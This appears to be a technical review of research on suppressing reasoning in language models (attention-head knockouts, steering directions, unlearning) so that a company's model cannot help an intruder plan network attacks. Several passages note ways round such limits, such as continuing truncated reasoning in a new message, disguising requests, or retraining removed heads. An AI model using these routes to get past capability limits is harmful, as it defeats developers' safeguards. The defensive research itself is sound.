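Nguyen and colleagues studied attention heads in models that write out their reasoning. Each puzzle consists of a list of facts, a list of rules and a question. For example, the facts might be that O, M, J and F are true, the rules might include "If O then U", "If M then N" and "If J, T then B", and the question might be whether N is true. After seeing several worked examples, the model writes its solution in steps. In each step it lists the known facts, applies a rule to one or two of them and adds the conclusion to the list.

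The researchers first looked for the points where models were least certain of the next token. Four models from different families hesitated in the same places, which correspond to three decisions in each step:

1. The model chooses a premise from the known facts, for instance M.
2. It decides whether to stop there or add another premise, since some rules need two.
3. It chooses the rule to apply, here "If M then N".

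After that, the model only has to write down N and copy it into the list of known facts, which it does with high confidence.

To find the attention heads responsible for each decision, Nguyen and colleagues wrote pairs of puzzles in which only that decision changed. They changed the choice of premise by replacing one of the known facts. To change the decision to stop, they rewrote two rules so that a premise that had been enough by itself now needed a second premise. They changed the choice of rule by moving the content of the right rule to a different number, or by replacing the selected premise with one that fits another rule.

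Few heads mattered at the moment of decision. Patching the top 30 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, about 3%, restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a premise or a rule, and the same proportion did so in the other models. For the decision to stop, patching the top 3% restored roughly 60% to 85%. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single head restored more than 30% for the choice of rule. Patching the top heads that pick up facts and rules from the puzzle, which are in earlier layers, usually restored much less. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that several heads carry the same information, so others can compensate when one fails.

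The researchers then zeroed the most important heads and counted how many reasoning steps were still correct. Before the intervention, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%. Disabling 3% of heads at random did little harm. The table shows the effect of disabling the heads behind all three decisions (about 3% of the total) and of disabling only those behind the choice of rule (about 1%). Both sets include the heads that fetch the relevant information. "Valid format" is the share of answers in which every line followed the template.

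| Model | All three decisions: correct steps | All three decisions: valid format | Choice of rule only: correct steps | Choice of rule only: valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.3% | 100% | 0.6% | 100% |
| phi-4 | 0.0% | 100% | 8.4% | 100% |

Disabling only the choice of rule gives better evidence than disabling all three decisions. With only that choice disabled, all four models kept to the template perfectly but got almost every step wrong. Qwen3-4B mostly stopped producing readable steps when all three were disabled, so its score of zero is weak evidence about its reasoning.

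The pattern was less clear on ProofWriter and ProntoQA, two established tests that state their facts and rules in English. With the heads for all three decisions disabled, phi-4 kept the format in over 99% of answers and scored 41% on ProofWriter, where guessing gives 33%, and 35% on ProntoQA, where guessing gives 50%. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on ProntoQA because it repeated itself until it ran out of space, without answering. The two Qwen models kept the format in 1% to 44% of answers. Much of the damage in these cases is broken output, which would be useless to the company's customers as well as to an intruder.

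A valid format is also weak evidence of fluency. A program checked only whether each line had the right shape, and the model had examples of that shape in its prompt. In one answer that followed the template, the puzzle said that every tumpus is a jompus, but the damaged phi-4 concluded that Rex was a "pmpus", a word that appears nowhere in the puzzle, and continued reasoning about pmpuses. In another example, it lost track of what the problem had said. The knock-out had evidently damaged the model's ability to use information in the prompt, which is unsurprising because the disabled heads include those that fetch the facts and rules. A customer-service model needs the same ability to summarise a contract.

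Nguyen and colleagues also gave the damaged models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In Qwen3-8B and phi-4, disabling the heads for a single decision did about as little harm as disabling random heads. It did more harm in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, especially with the heads for choosing a rule. Disabling the heads for all three decisions lowered MMLU scores further, though it hurt deduction far more. The researchers acknowledge that zeroing the heads may have caused some of this harm by pushing activations outside their normal range.

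Solving these puzzles involves dependent steps but little planning. Choosing the order of the search comes closest to planning. A solver can explore all the immediate consequences of the known facts before going further, or follow one line of inference as far as it leads. Nguyen and colleagues changed the search order in the worked examples and looked for heads that picked up the strategy. They found some, but the effect was weaker and varied more between models and prompt formats. Heads that carry out a single step therefore seem easier to locate than heads that direct a whole solution, and the proposal mainly targets the second ability.

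### Signs that reasoning is spread out

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to write much longer chains of thought, which averaged 144 sentences on the problems analysed. The researchers identified *receiver heads*, attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences in the chain, often ones that state a plan or cast doubt on an earlier result. When they had the model rewrite its solution from various points, changing a sentence of this kind altered the final answer more than changing a routine calculation did. Receiver heads are therefore a plausible place to look for planning.

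The researchers disabled these heads while the model attempted 32 competition mathematics problems, 16 times each. The intact model got 64% right. Disabling 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference, whether they were receiver heads or random heads from the same layers. With 256 disabled, accuracy was 49% for receiver heads and 53% for random ones. With 512 disabled, it was 28% for receiver heads and 37% for random ones. This last gap is statistically significant, so receiver heads matter more than others. But disabling about a quarter of the heads at random lowered accuracy by 27 points, and targeting receiver heads instead lowered it by only about ten more.

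Deduction collapsed after Nguyen and colleagues disabled 3% of heads, while mathematics survived when Bogdan and colleagues disabled 7%. This difference is probably due in part to how the researchers chose the heads. Nguyen and colleagues selected heads by their measured effect on the answer, whereas Bogdan and colleagues selected them by where the heads direct attention. Bogdan and colleagues showed that receiver heads are not a critical set in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but the model may still have a small set of critical heads without an unusual attention pattern.

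The tasks may also explain the difference. A model that writes thousands of tokens can go back after a mistake and try another method, while the fixed template in the deduction puzzles leaves little room for that. Planning an intrusion resembles the long mathematical solutions in this respect, so a knock-out that stops a model from following a template might only slow down a model that an intruder is using.

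Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning depends most on the middle layers, though not on a small group of heads. They scored each head by whether it tended to combine information with other heads or preserve it. Most of the combining heads were in the middle layers, which also represented abstract patterns in a similar way whatever the words, so that "cat dog dog cat" resembled "oil pig pig oil". They then disabled heads in Gemma3-12B-IT one after another. Accuracy fell most when they started with the combining heads, least when they started with the preserving heads, and moderately when they removed heads at random. The moderate drop suggests that reasoning also relies on heads outside the combining group.

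Cutting whole middle layers could damage language as well as reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested mathematical and symbolic tasks, so they didn't measure the effect on language. In Han and colleagues' study, language neurons and reasoning neurons were largely different but occupied the same middle and late layers, so removing a whole layer would remove both.

### Arithmetic and logic come apart

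Scores on mathematics problems may not measure the kind of reasoning the developer wants to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model's weights directly, without selecting any heads or neurons, to try to stop it from reciting passages of its training data. They then tested what else had changed.

Their method relies on *curvature*, which measures how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Moving the weights in a direction that many texts depend on raises the error on all of them, but if only one memorized passage depends on that direction, the error rises on that passage and the average hardly changes. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for memorization.

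Merullo and colleagues wrote each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

where $v_j$ is a direction in the layer's input, $u_i$ is a direction in its output and $C_{ij}$ is the weight of that pair. They estimated the curvature of each piece as $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Here $\mu_j$ measures how active the input direction is over a large sample of text, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the error depends on the output direction. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B.

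The edited model completed 3.4% of a set of memorized training passages word for word, compared with 99.9% before. Its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

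The damage to mathematics could be narrow. On a problem that asked for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same working as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. To explain this, Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized many sums, or that it may calculate with precise machinery that few other tasks use.

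Arithmetic and logic can therefore fail separately. A developer who tested this edit only on mathematics would see scores fall by around 30% and might not notice that logic, which matters more for planning an intrusion, was unaffected.

Han and colleagues group arithmetic and logic in one domain because the human brain appears to handle both in one network, and they found that the two share neurons. This is compatible with logic surviving the edit by Merullo and colleagues. Two formal tasks have only about 14% of their combined top neurons in common, so an edit could damage one and spare the other. Merullo and colleagues also changed only a small part of the network, so logic may have survived because other layers could support it.

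The edit does nearly the opposite of what the broadband company wants, because it weakens recall, a shallow language skill, and preserves logic. Reversing it would mean deleting the directions with high curvature, but most texts share those directions, so fluent language would probably fail along with logic. Even the original edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error, from 19.0 to 22.8.

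### Heads that appear during training for reasoning

Reasoning might be easier to remove if a model acquired it late. Developers usually improve a pretrained model's reasoning through further training, called *post-training*. If this makes additional attention heads contribute to problem solving, disabling those heads might restore the fluent model that existed before.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared models before and after post-training. They traced the network of heads and MLP layers that each model used on mathematics problems, and called a head *emergent* if it joined that network only after post-training. Fine-tuning on worked solutions added many emergent heads, most of which remained until the end of training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, added fewer, and these joined and left the network as the rewards rose and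 fell. In a model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger one, about two thirds of the heads that the original model had used were still active, so the new network built on the original one.

Disabling emergent heads had inconsistent effects. Park and colleagues zeroed between five and ten of them in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested both on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition with 30 problems. The model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem, while the model with 7 billion rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Both did somewhat worse on an easier competition. In a third model, which the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, disabling about ten emergent heads sharply lowered every score, often to almost zero.

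However, a score near zero doesn't prove that the disabled heads were for reasoning. When Park and colleagues disabled a few heads linked to trivia questions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored zero on all four tests, including the mathematics competitions. Those heads presumably do something the model needs for any task. To call a head a reasoning head, researchers also have to show that the model can still do other tasks without it.

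The same study suggests that models can reroute their computation. Qwen3-8B has a setting that turns off its written thinking. It solved 80% of the AIME problems with thinking on and 30% with thinking off, but it used many more heads with thinking off. Park and colleagues interpret this as compensation for the missing written steps. Disabling some of the extra heads raised the AIME score from 30% to 36.6% but lowered the score on the easier competition from 67.4% to 61.4%, so these heads were not simply a substitute for thinking. Still, a developer who blocks one way of reaching an answer should expect the model to make more use of others, even without further training.

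### Necessity and permanence

A good knock-out experiment can show that a model, as it stands, needs certain parts for a certain task. The evidence is strong when disabling those parts ruins performance on the task and disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts in the same layers does not. Nguyen and colleagues meet this standard for their deduction puzzles. Backup heads can still make an important head look unnecessary, and replacing a head's output with an unnatural value such as zero can make an unimportant head look essential by disrupting the layers above it.

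Even when an experiment correctly shows that a model needs certain attention heads or neurons, the result applies only to the tasks tested. The model may also need them to summarise a contract, and it may have another way to plan an intrusion.

Like steering, most of these experiments suppress an ability without permanently removing it, because they leave the weights unchanged. A developer could delete the weights of the chosen heads from the published file, but the rest of the network would remain, including the early layers that pick up facts and rules and any heads that already duplicate the work of the deleted ones. Fine-tuning might then teach some of the remaining heads to take over. Merullo and colleagues did change the weights, but they do not claim to have fully removed the memorized text, and they expect that it would tend to resurface after further training.

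Reasoning may even be easier to restore if it can be disabled by removing only a few heads. If a model can no longer deduce after a developer removes 1% of its heads, someone who wants the ability back may only need to retrain a similar number. Experiments that retrain the damaged model can measure how many examples that would take.

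## Experiments that steer a model away from reasoning while it runs

Steering acts on the sum of everything the network has computed up to some layer, so a developer only needs to find a direction in that sum that correlates with reasoning, rather than the right heads or neurons to knock out. The program that runs the broadband company's model could then weaken this direction at every token. Researchers have found several directions that change how a model reasons, but many of them mainly change how long it writes or which words it uses.

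### How to find a direction and remove it

The usual method is *difference in means*. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Suppose $A$ contains arithmetic problems and $B$ contains questions about capital cities. The subtraction roughly cancels whatever the two sets share, such as being questions in English, and leaves every systematic difference between them. These differences may include reasoning, but they also include the presence of digits, and the subtraction cannot separate the two.

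There are two ways to use the direction. The first adds a multiple of it to the activations,

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

where a negative $\lambda$ weakens whatever $r$ represents. The second *projects out* the direction. Researchers scale $r$ to length 1 and subtract exactly as much of it as $h$ contains:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Let $h = (2, 1, 2)$ and $r = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. Then $h \cdot r = 0 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, and subtracting $2.2\,r = (0, 1.32, 1.76)$ gives $h' = (2, -0.32, 0.24)$. The component of $h'$ along $r$ is zero, since $-0.32 \times 0.6 + 0.24 \times 0.8 = 0$. Adding the direction with $\lambda = -1$ instead gives $(2, 0.4, 1.2)$, which reduces the component along $r$ from 2.2 to 1.2.

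Addition thus removes the same amount at every token, which may be too little at one and so much at another that the network receives values it never normally produces. Projection adjusts the amount to each token, but it leaves everything perpendicular to $r$ unchanged, so any reasoning the model represents in other directions survives.

### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

The result closest to what the company wants comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question in a large multiple-choice exam required. They then made one set from the high-rated questions and mathematics word problems, and another from the low-rated questions and trivia. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a single direction separated the two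 sets across subjects and languages. In one model, a question's position along the direction closely followed GPT-4o's rating (rank correlation 0.84). Programming problems, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary.

Hong and colleagues then added positive or negative multiples of the direction while the models answered. Weakening the direction steadily raised accuracy on the exam's recall questions. With the strength tuned for these questions, one model improved from 37.5% to 50.1%. Accuracy on reasoning questions fell, and it fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. GSM-Symbolic consists of 5,000 variants of 100 GSM8K problems, with changed numbers and other details. A slight weakening even raised accuracy on GSM8K a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K in training and partly answered it from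 memory.

This looks like a loss of ability, because the models' recall improved but they gave more wrong answers to problems they had to work out. A developer who tests a limited model on familiar problems, such as those in a well-known benchmark, may therefore mistake recall for remaining reasoning ability.

However, the models still solved some of the new problems at the strongest setting. Hong and colleagues also studied mostly problems with short answers, and did not establish how the direction affects deliberate reasoning in a long chain of thought. Better recall of exam facts also does not guarantee that the model can still summarise a contract.

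### Making the model think for less time

Models trained to write long chains of thought write more for harder problems. According to *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the approximate length is set before the model begins writing. A linear formula, applied to the activations at the marker that opens the model's thinking, predicted the number of thinking tokens with a correlation above 0.8.

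To find the direction behind this, the researchers used competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They subtracted the average activation for the easiest level from the average for each of the other four. The four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), and harder problems produced longer vectors.

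Sheng and colleagues then added the average of the four with $\lambda$ between −0.2 and 0.2. Negative values shortened the thinking without changing the length of the final answer, and they generally lowered accuracy. Positive values sometimes raised accuracy. One model with 14 billion weights rose from 61% to 67% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

The direction works by changing the score of the token that ends the thinking. A negative $\lambda$ makes the model more likely to stop thinking, and the study reports no evidence that it makes the individual steps worse. Its effect is therefore similar to a cap on thinking tokens. A cap makes some problems unsolvable in one reply, but an intruder could paste the unfinished reasoning into a new message and ask the model to continue.

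Shortening a model's thinking need not lower accuracy much. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 32 billion weights each. In about 87% of solutions, the model proposed only one answer but repeated it many times while checking its work. The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence after each proposal and computed a direction from the difference between high and low ratings. Strengthening this direction partway through a solution removed, on average, about 1,300 tokens and four further proposals, with little loss of accuracy.

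This mostly removed repeated checking. Sheng and colleagues may have seen accuracy drop because their models stopped before reaching an answer, though the two teams also used different directions and strengths. In either case, a developer cannot use the length of the chain of thought to measure how much reasoning a limiter has removed.

### Suppressing single habits

Another approach is to target the behaviors that distinguish models trained to think at length. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared five such models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The thinking models wrote about twice as many sentences, and more of those sentences involved *backtracking* (abandoning one approach for another), expressing uncertainty or testing examples.

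Venhoff and colleagues found a direction for each habit and steered three models on 50 new tasks. Subtracting a direction made its habit rarer, and adding it made the habit more common. But the researchers measured how much of the text showed the habit, not how many problems the models solved, so the experiment shows that steering can control style but doesn't establish whether it affects ability. They also chose not to steer deduction, which the company would most need to weaken. Deduction took up a similar share of the text in both kinds of model, and the researchers regard it as fundamental to any language model.

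Two small tests did measure accuracy. Both used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), researchers subtracted a feature linked to checking an answer from several perspectives, at every step of the solution. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), researchers steered a feature linked to conversational surprise, as in "Wait, let me see". They tested the model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Strengthening the feature doubled accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, but weakening it reduced accuracy only to 23.8%.

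These habits help, but models can mostly do without any one of them. A model may also keep backtracking without writing words like "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason in their activations instead of in writing. In 32% of cases, the model's preferred answer stayed on one option for at least three internal steps, then switched permanently to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in those cases. The company's model would probably have a different design, but the absence of "wait" from its text wouldn't show that it had stopped backtracking.

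### Steering a planned word

Experiments on multistep planning inside a language model cover a much shorter span than a network intrusion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for such planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the planned word so that it fits.

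Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent "accountant". They found features that represented the coming noun. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an" but had almost no effect when the right article was "a", the more common choice. Raising the features to five times their usual activation helped models that had failed to produce "an" when it was correct.

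Suppressing this planning therefore damaged grammar, which the company wants to keep. But Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for separate tasks, and they describe these models' planning abilities as piecemeal. A limiter might therefore be able to suppress longer plans without damaging grammar, though a developer may have to find and suppress many mechanisms, one for each kind of plan.

Rhyming couplets test a slightly longer span. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model could write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model could still plan, since it found another rhyme and a line that suited it, so a limiter has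 to stop such replacement plans as well as the original one.

Maar and colleagues steered 23 open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, by changing the activations at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. They conclude that even the smallest of these models plan. Hanna and Ameisen are more doubtful that models plan couplets. When they suppressed the original rhyme and strengthened a new one, their larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words in between made the new rhyme no easier to reach, so they found forward planning without much backward planning.

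Some of this apparent planning may just be the model referring back to earlier words. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that they could predict the coming rhyme, on average eight tokens ahead, from the activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of second lines to the other rhyme. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although the rhyme was also predictable from their activations. Those two models kept referring back to the last word of the first line, so steering them at the line break would leave the rhyme intact.

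How far ahead a model computes seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed their activations into short codes. They then measured how much knowing the codes for the computation before the first output token reduced uncertainty about the codes for each later token, a quantity called *mutual information*. When the models wrote sentences in an invented grammar, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. When the models had to find a path of four or six points through a network, it stayed high, and the early computation also carried information about correct paths that the model did not take.

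Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not suppress anything, so their results show what information the activations contain but not whether the model depends on it. Even their longest path is far shorter than a forty-step intrusion, and none of these studies tested whether suppressing a planned word or rhyme affects a plan of that length.

### Features that respond to words such as "wait"

A feature that is active during reasoning may only be detecting the vocabulary of reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using 22 combinations of model, layer and data. In each, they picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between worked solutions and ordinary web text. They then took a few of the words most associated with each feature, such as three single words or one three-word phrase, and inserted them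 into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

The researchers had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, test 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, it tried to write text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and to reword genuine reasoning so that the feature did not activate. It succeeded so consistently that none of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook explanations.

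Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the activation during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v + b\,g$$

where $v$ is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is the content of the reasoning, which varies from one problem to the next and spreads over many directions. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty for every active feature. It can represent the cue with one feature, but it needs many weakly active ones for the content, and the penalty pushes these towards zero. In this simplified model, the share of the content that survives shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

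The criticism applies to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a model may still represent reasoning across many features, or in a way that no linear method would find. The direction Hong and colleagues identified is not a single feature of this kind. It also separated questions in several languages, so a few English cue words are unlikely to explain the result. It could still reflect some other difference between the two sets of questions, such as the presence of a calculation.

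A single direction may also miss some kinds of reasoning. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang and Lei, 2026) derived separate directions for deduction, induction (inferring a rule from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). The three were nearly perpendicular, so projecting one out would leave the other two almost intact. This is moderate evidence against a single direction that controls all reasoning. However, Wang and Lei used a different dataset for each kind, which could itself make the directions differ, and strengthening any of the three slightly improved performance on GSM8K. They did not test weakening the directions.

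### Separating lost reasoning from general damage

Steering a model hard enough in almost any direction will make it fail. Ma and colleagues amplified three of their supposed reasoning features in one model. Amplifying one of them cut accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, from 37.9% to 13.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A similar drop after weakening a "reasoning" feature would therefore be poor evidence that the model has lost the ability to reason.

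Such drops often come with broken text. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), researchers steered features in two Llama models and rated the coherence of each answer. The least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent 70% to 90%. They interpret this as evidence that steering disrupts the computation behind accurate reasoning. They may be right, but a limiter that works this way also damages the model's language.

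A control helps to distinguish a targeted effect from general damage. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) subtracted representations that a model had built up while working on a problem, then compared the result with subtracting shuffled versions of the same representations. Purely random vectors did too little damage to be a fair comparison. The real representations lowered accuracy by only 2.9% more than the shuffled ones, so the total drop in accuracy would have overstated their specific effect.

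*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an attempt to push agents towards a chosen action by adding a direction associated with that action near the end of their reasoning. The agents switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size, so the method had no targeted effect. The test tried to change the agents' choice of action rather than remove an ability, but the failure matters because a would-be intruder would use an agent.

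A direction in a model's activations that predicts good reasoning does not necessarily control it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million weights to play a version of Countdown in which it marks each return to an earlier position. They could predict quite reliably from its activations whether it would reach a correct answer. Yet in their tests on attention heads, the best steering fixed only five of 256 games and spoiled three or four others. Steering more often mainly spoiled more games.

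Besides spoiling games, steering changed whether the model's final expressions were readable at all, which again looks more like general disruption than a switch for reasoning. The spoiled games may therefore not be encouraging for the company, even though it wants to weaken the model, whereas the researchers wanted to improve it. The model was also small, and larger ones might not behave the same way.

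### Using steering on a live service

Steering has practical advantages over retraining for a company that runs the model on its own servers. It adds one small calculation per token at the chosen layer. If customers complain that the model now gets the router question wrong, the company can immediately restore the original model by setting $\lambda$ back to zero.

The company can also set $\lambda$ separately for each request, using zero for a question about a bill and a strong value for a question about network configuration. But it then needs a way to sort the requests, and an intruder will try to make theirs look like questions about bills. A fixed $\lambda$ avoids this problem but weakens the answers for everyone.

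A customer who can only send prompts cannot switch steering off directly, but may be able to counteract it, because prompts also change the activations. If the company subtracts a fixed amount of $r$, a prompt that makes the model represent more of $r$ could in principle offset the subtraction. Projection prevents this by removing the entire component along $r$, but it does not remove reasoning that the model represents in other directions.

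Steering does not restrain anyone who has the weights, because they can run the model without the steering step. The developer could prevent this by building the projection into the published weights, replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the activations with $(I - r r^{\top})W$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. But steering would then be an edit to the weights, which further training could reverse.

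## Experiments that train reasoning out or build it to be removable

Instead of relying on a steering step, a developer can train the model until it reasons badly, or train it from the start so that its reasoning sits in a removable part. Both methods change the weights, so nobody can undo them by deleting a line of code. Most experiments of this kind target facts or questions with one-word answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about multistep planning.

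### The two terms of the training objective

Unlearning usually minimises the sum of two losses, as in the experiment on reinventing algorithms. A forgetting loss penalises the unwanted ability, and a weighted retention loss penalises changes to everything else. Li, Chen and Ding (2026) note in *CiPO* that most methods share this form but define the two losses differently.

*Gradient ascent* lowers the probability of the right answer by using its logarithm as the forgetting loss. This loss has no minimum. Every tenfold cut in the probability, such as from 10% to 1%, lowers it by 2.3, so the loss can keep falling as training damages the model, long after the model has stopped giving the answer. *Refusal training* instead makes a reply such as "I don't know" more probable. *Representation misdirection* pushes the activations on the forget examples towards a target, often a random vector, so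 that later layers receive noise.

The retention loss protects only the abilities its examples test. If the examples are all encyclopaedia articles, the loss does not increase when the broadband company's model gets the router question wrong. The developer can add thousands of similar questions, but they may also protect the mechanisms that the model uses for long plans.

### Making right and wrong answers equally likely

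In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) designed a training loss that makes a model forget skills. They wanted to learn how models store skills rather than to make a product safer. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights.

They begin by attaching a *low-rank adapter* to each weight matrix $W$ in the attention and MLP layers:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If the rank $r$ is 2, $A$ has two rows and $B$ has two columns. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, the adapter has 8,000 numbers, compared with 4 million in the matrix itself. The adapter can change the layer's output along only two directions.

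Each training example has a prompt, a right answer and a wrong one, such as "Cat is to kitten as dog is to", "puppy" and "cat". Training shrinks the gap

$$\log p(\text{right}) - \log p(\text{wrong})$$

towards zero. If the model gives "puppy" a probability of 60% and "cat" 2%, the gap is about 3.4. At zero, the model finds the two words equally likely.

To preserve the model's other behaviour, the researchers pair each example with a passage of ordinary text and penalise the squared size of what the adapters add to the activations on that passage. The adapters thus learn to act on analogies and do almost nothing elsewhere. Two more penalties keep the adapters small and concentrate them in a few places.

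Accuracy on analogies fell by 0.20. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed at 11.1, and the average score on 24 varied tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.48. Fu and colleagues also tried eight methods that locate important components and add noise to them. The best one lowered accuracy on analogies by 0.11 and raised perplexity to 15.3.

The model was still far from losing the skill. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. In a separate run, the unedited model scored 79.5% on analogies, so a 20-point fall would leave it at about 60%. Each test set also has only about 20 to 40 questions, so a fall of that size is only four to eight questions.

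The separate run used an instruction-tuned version of the model, and its results varied widely between skills. Before the edits, perplexity was 11.12 and the general score was 0.497.

| Target skill | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100% | 0% | 11.11 | 0.516 |
| Logic | 93.9% | 51.5% | 11.29 | 0.460 |
| Reasoning about time | 65.0% | 37.5% | 11.36 | 0.486 |
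| Reasoning about causes | 80.0% | 70.0% | 11.49 | 0.489 |
| Analogies | 79.5% | 75.0% | 11.41 | 0.507 |
| Reasoning about space | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.04 | 0.519 |

Accuracy on logic questions fell to the level of guessing, but the adapters could have caused this just by making "yes" less probable, without removing a kind of reasoning. In the examples Fu and colleagues give, the right answer to every yes-or-no logic question is "yes". A typical question is whether a robin can fly if all birds can fly and a robin is a bird.

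The zero accuracy in mathematics is odd for a different reason. If accuracy means the same thing in this run, a model that could no longer do mathematics would still be right about half the time by chance. A model that always prefers the wrong answer can probably still tell it from the right one. The forgetting loss allows this because the gap can fall below zero.

The method also worked on larger models, though unevenly. When the researchers targeted common-sense reasoning in six models with up to 9 billion weights, accuracy fell by 0.10 to 0.38, while general scores moved by at most 0.03. The adapters for language tasks resembled one another more than they resembled those for reasoning tasks, and the largest changes were in later layers for complex reasoning than for basic language. These results are mild evidence that training can target reasoning and language separately. But the tests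 used single-word answers, and a model that can't pick the right word immediately may still reach it by writing out the steps.

### Blocking a skill instead of removing it

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) reports much larger losses. For most of the skills tested, its better method cut performance on the target skill by over 80% in relative terms. Performance on other skills and on general knowledge fell by less than 10%. The skills were school mathematics, Python programming and reading comprehension in seven languages, and the models had between 2 and 70 billion parameters.

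The method involves no training. The researchers run the model on questions that need the target skill, and record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each MLP neuron's activation. These define a box around the typical activations. A new query lies inside the box if

$$\mu_i - \alpha\sigma_i < v_i < \mu_i + \alpha\sigma_i \quad \text{for every neuron } i$$

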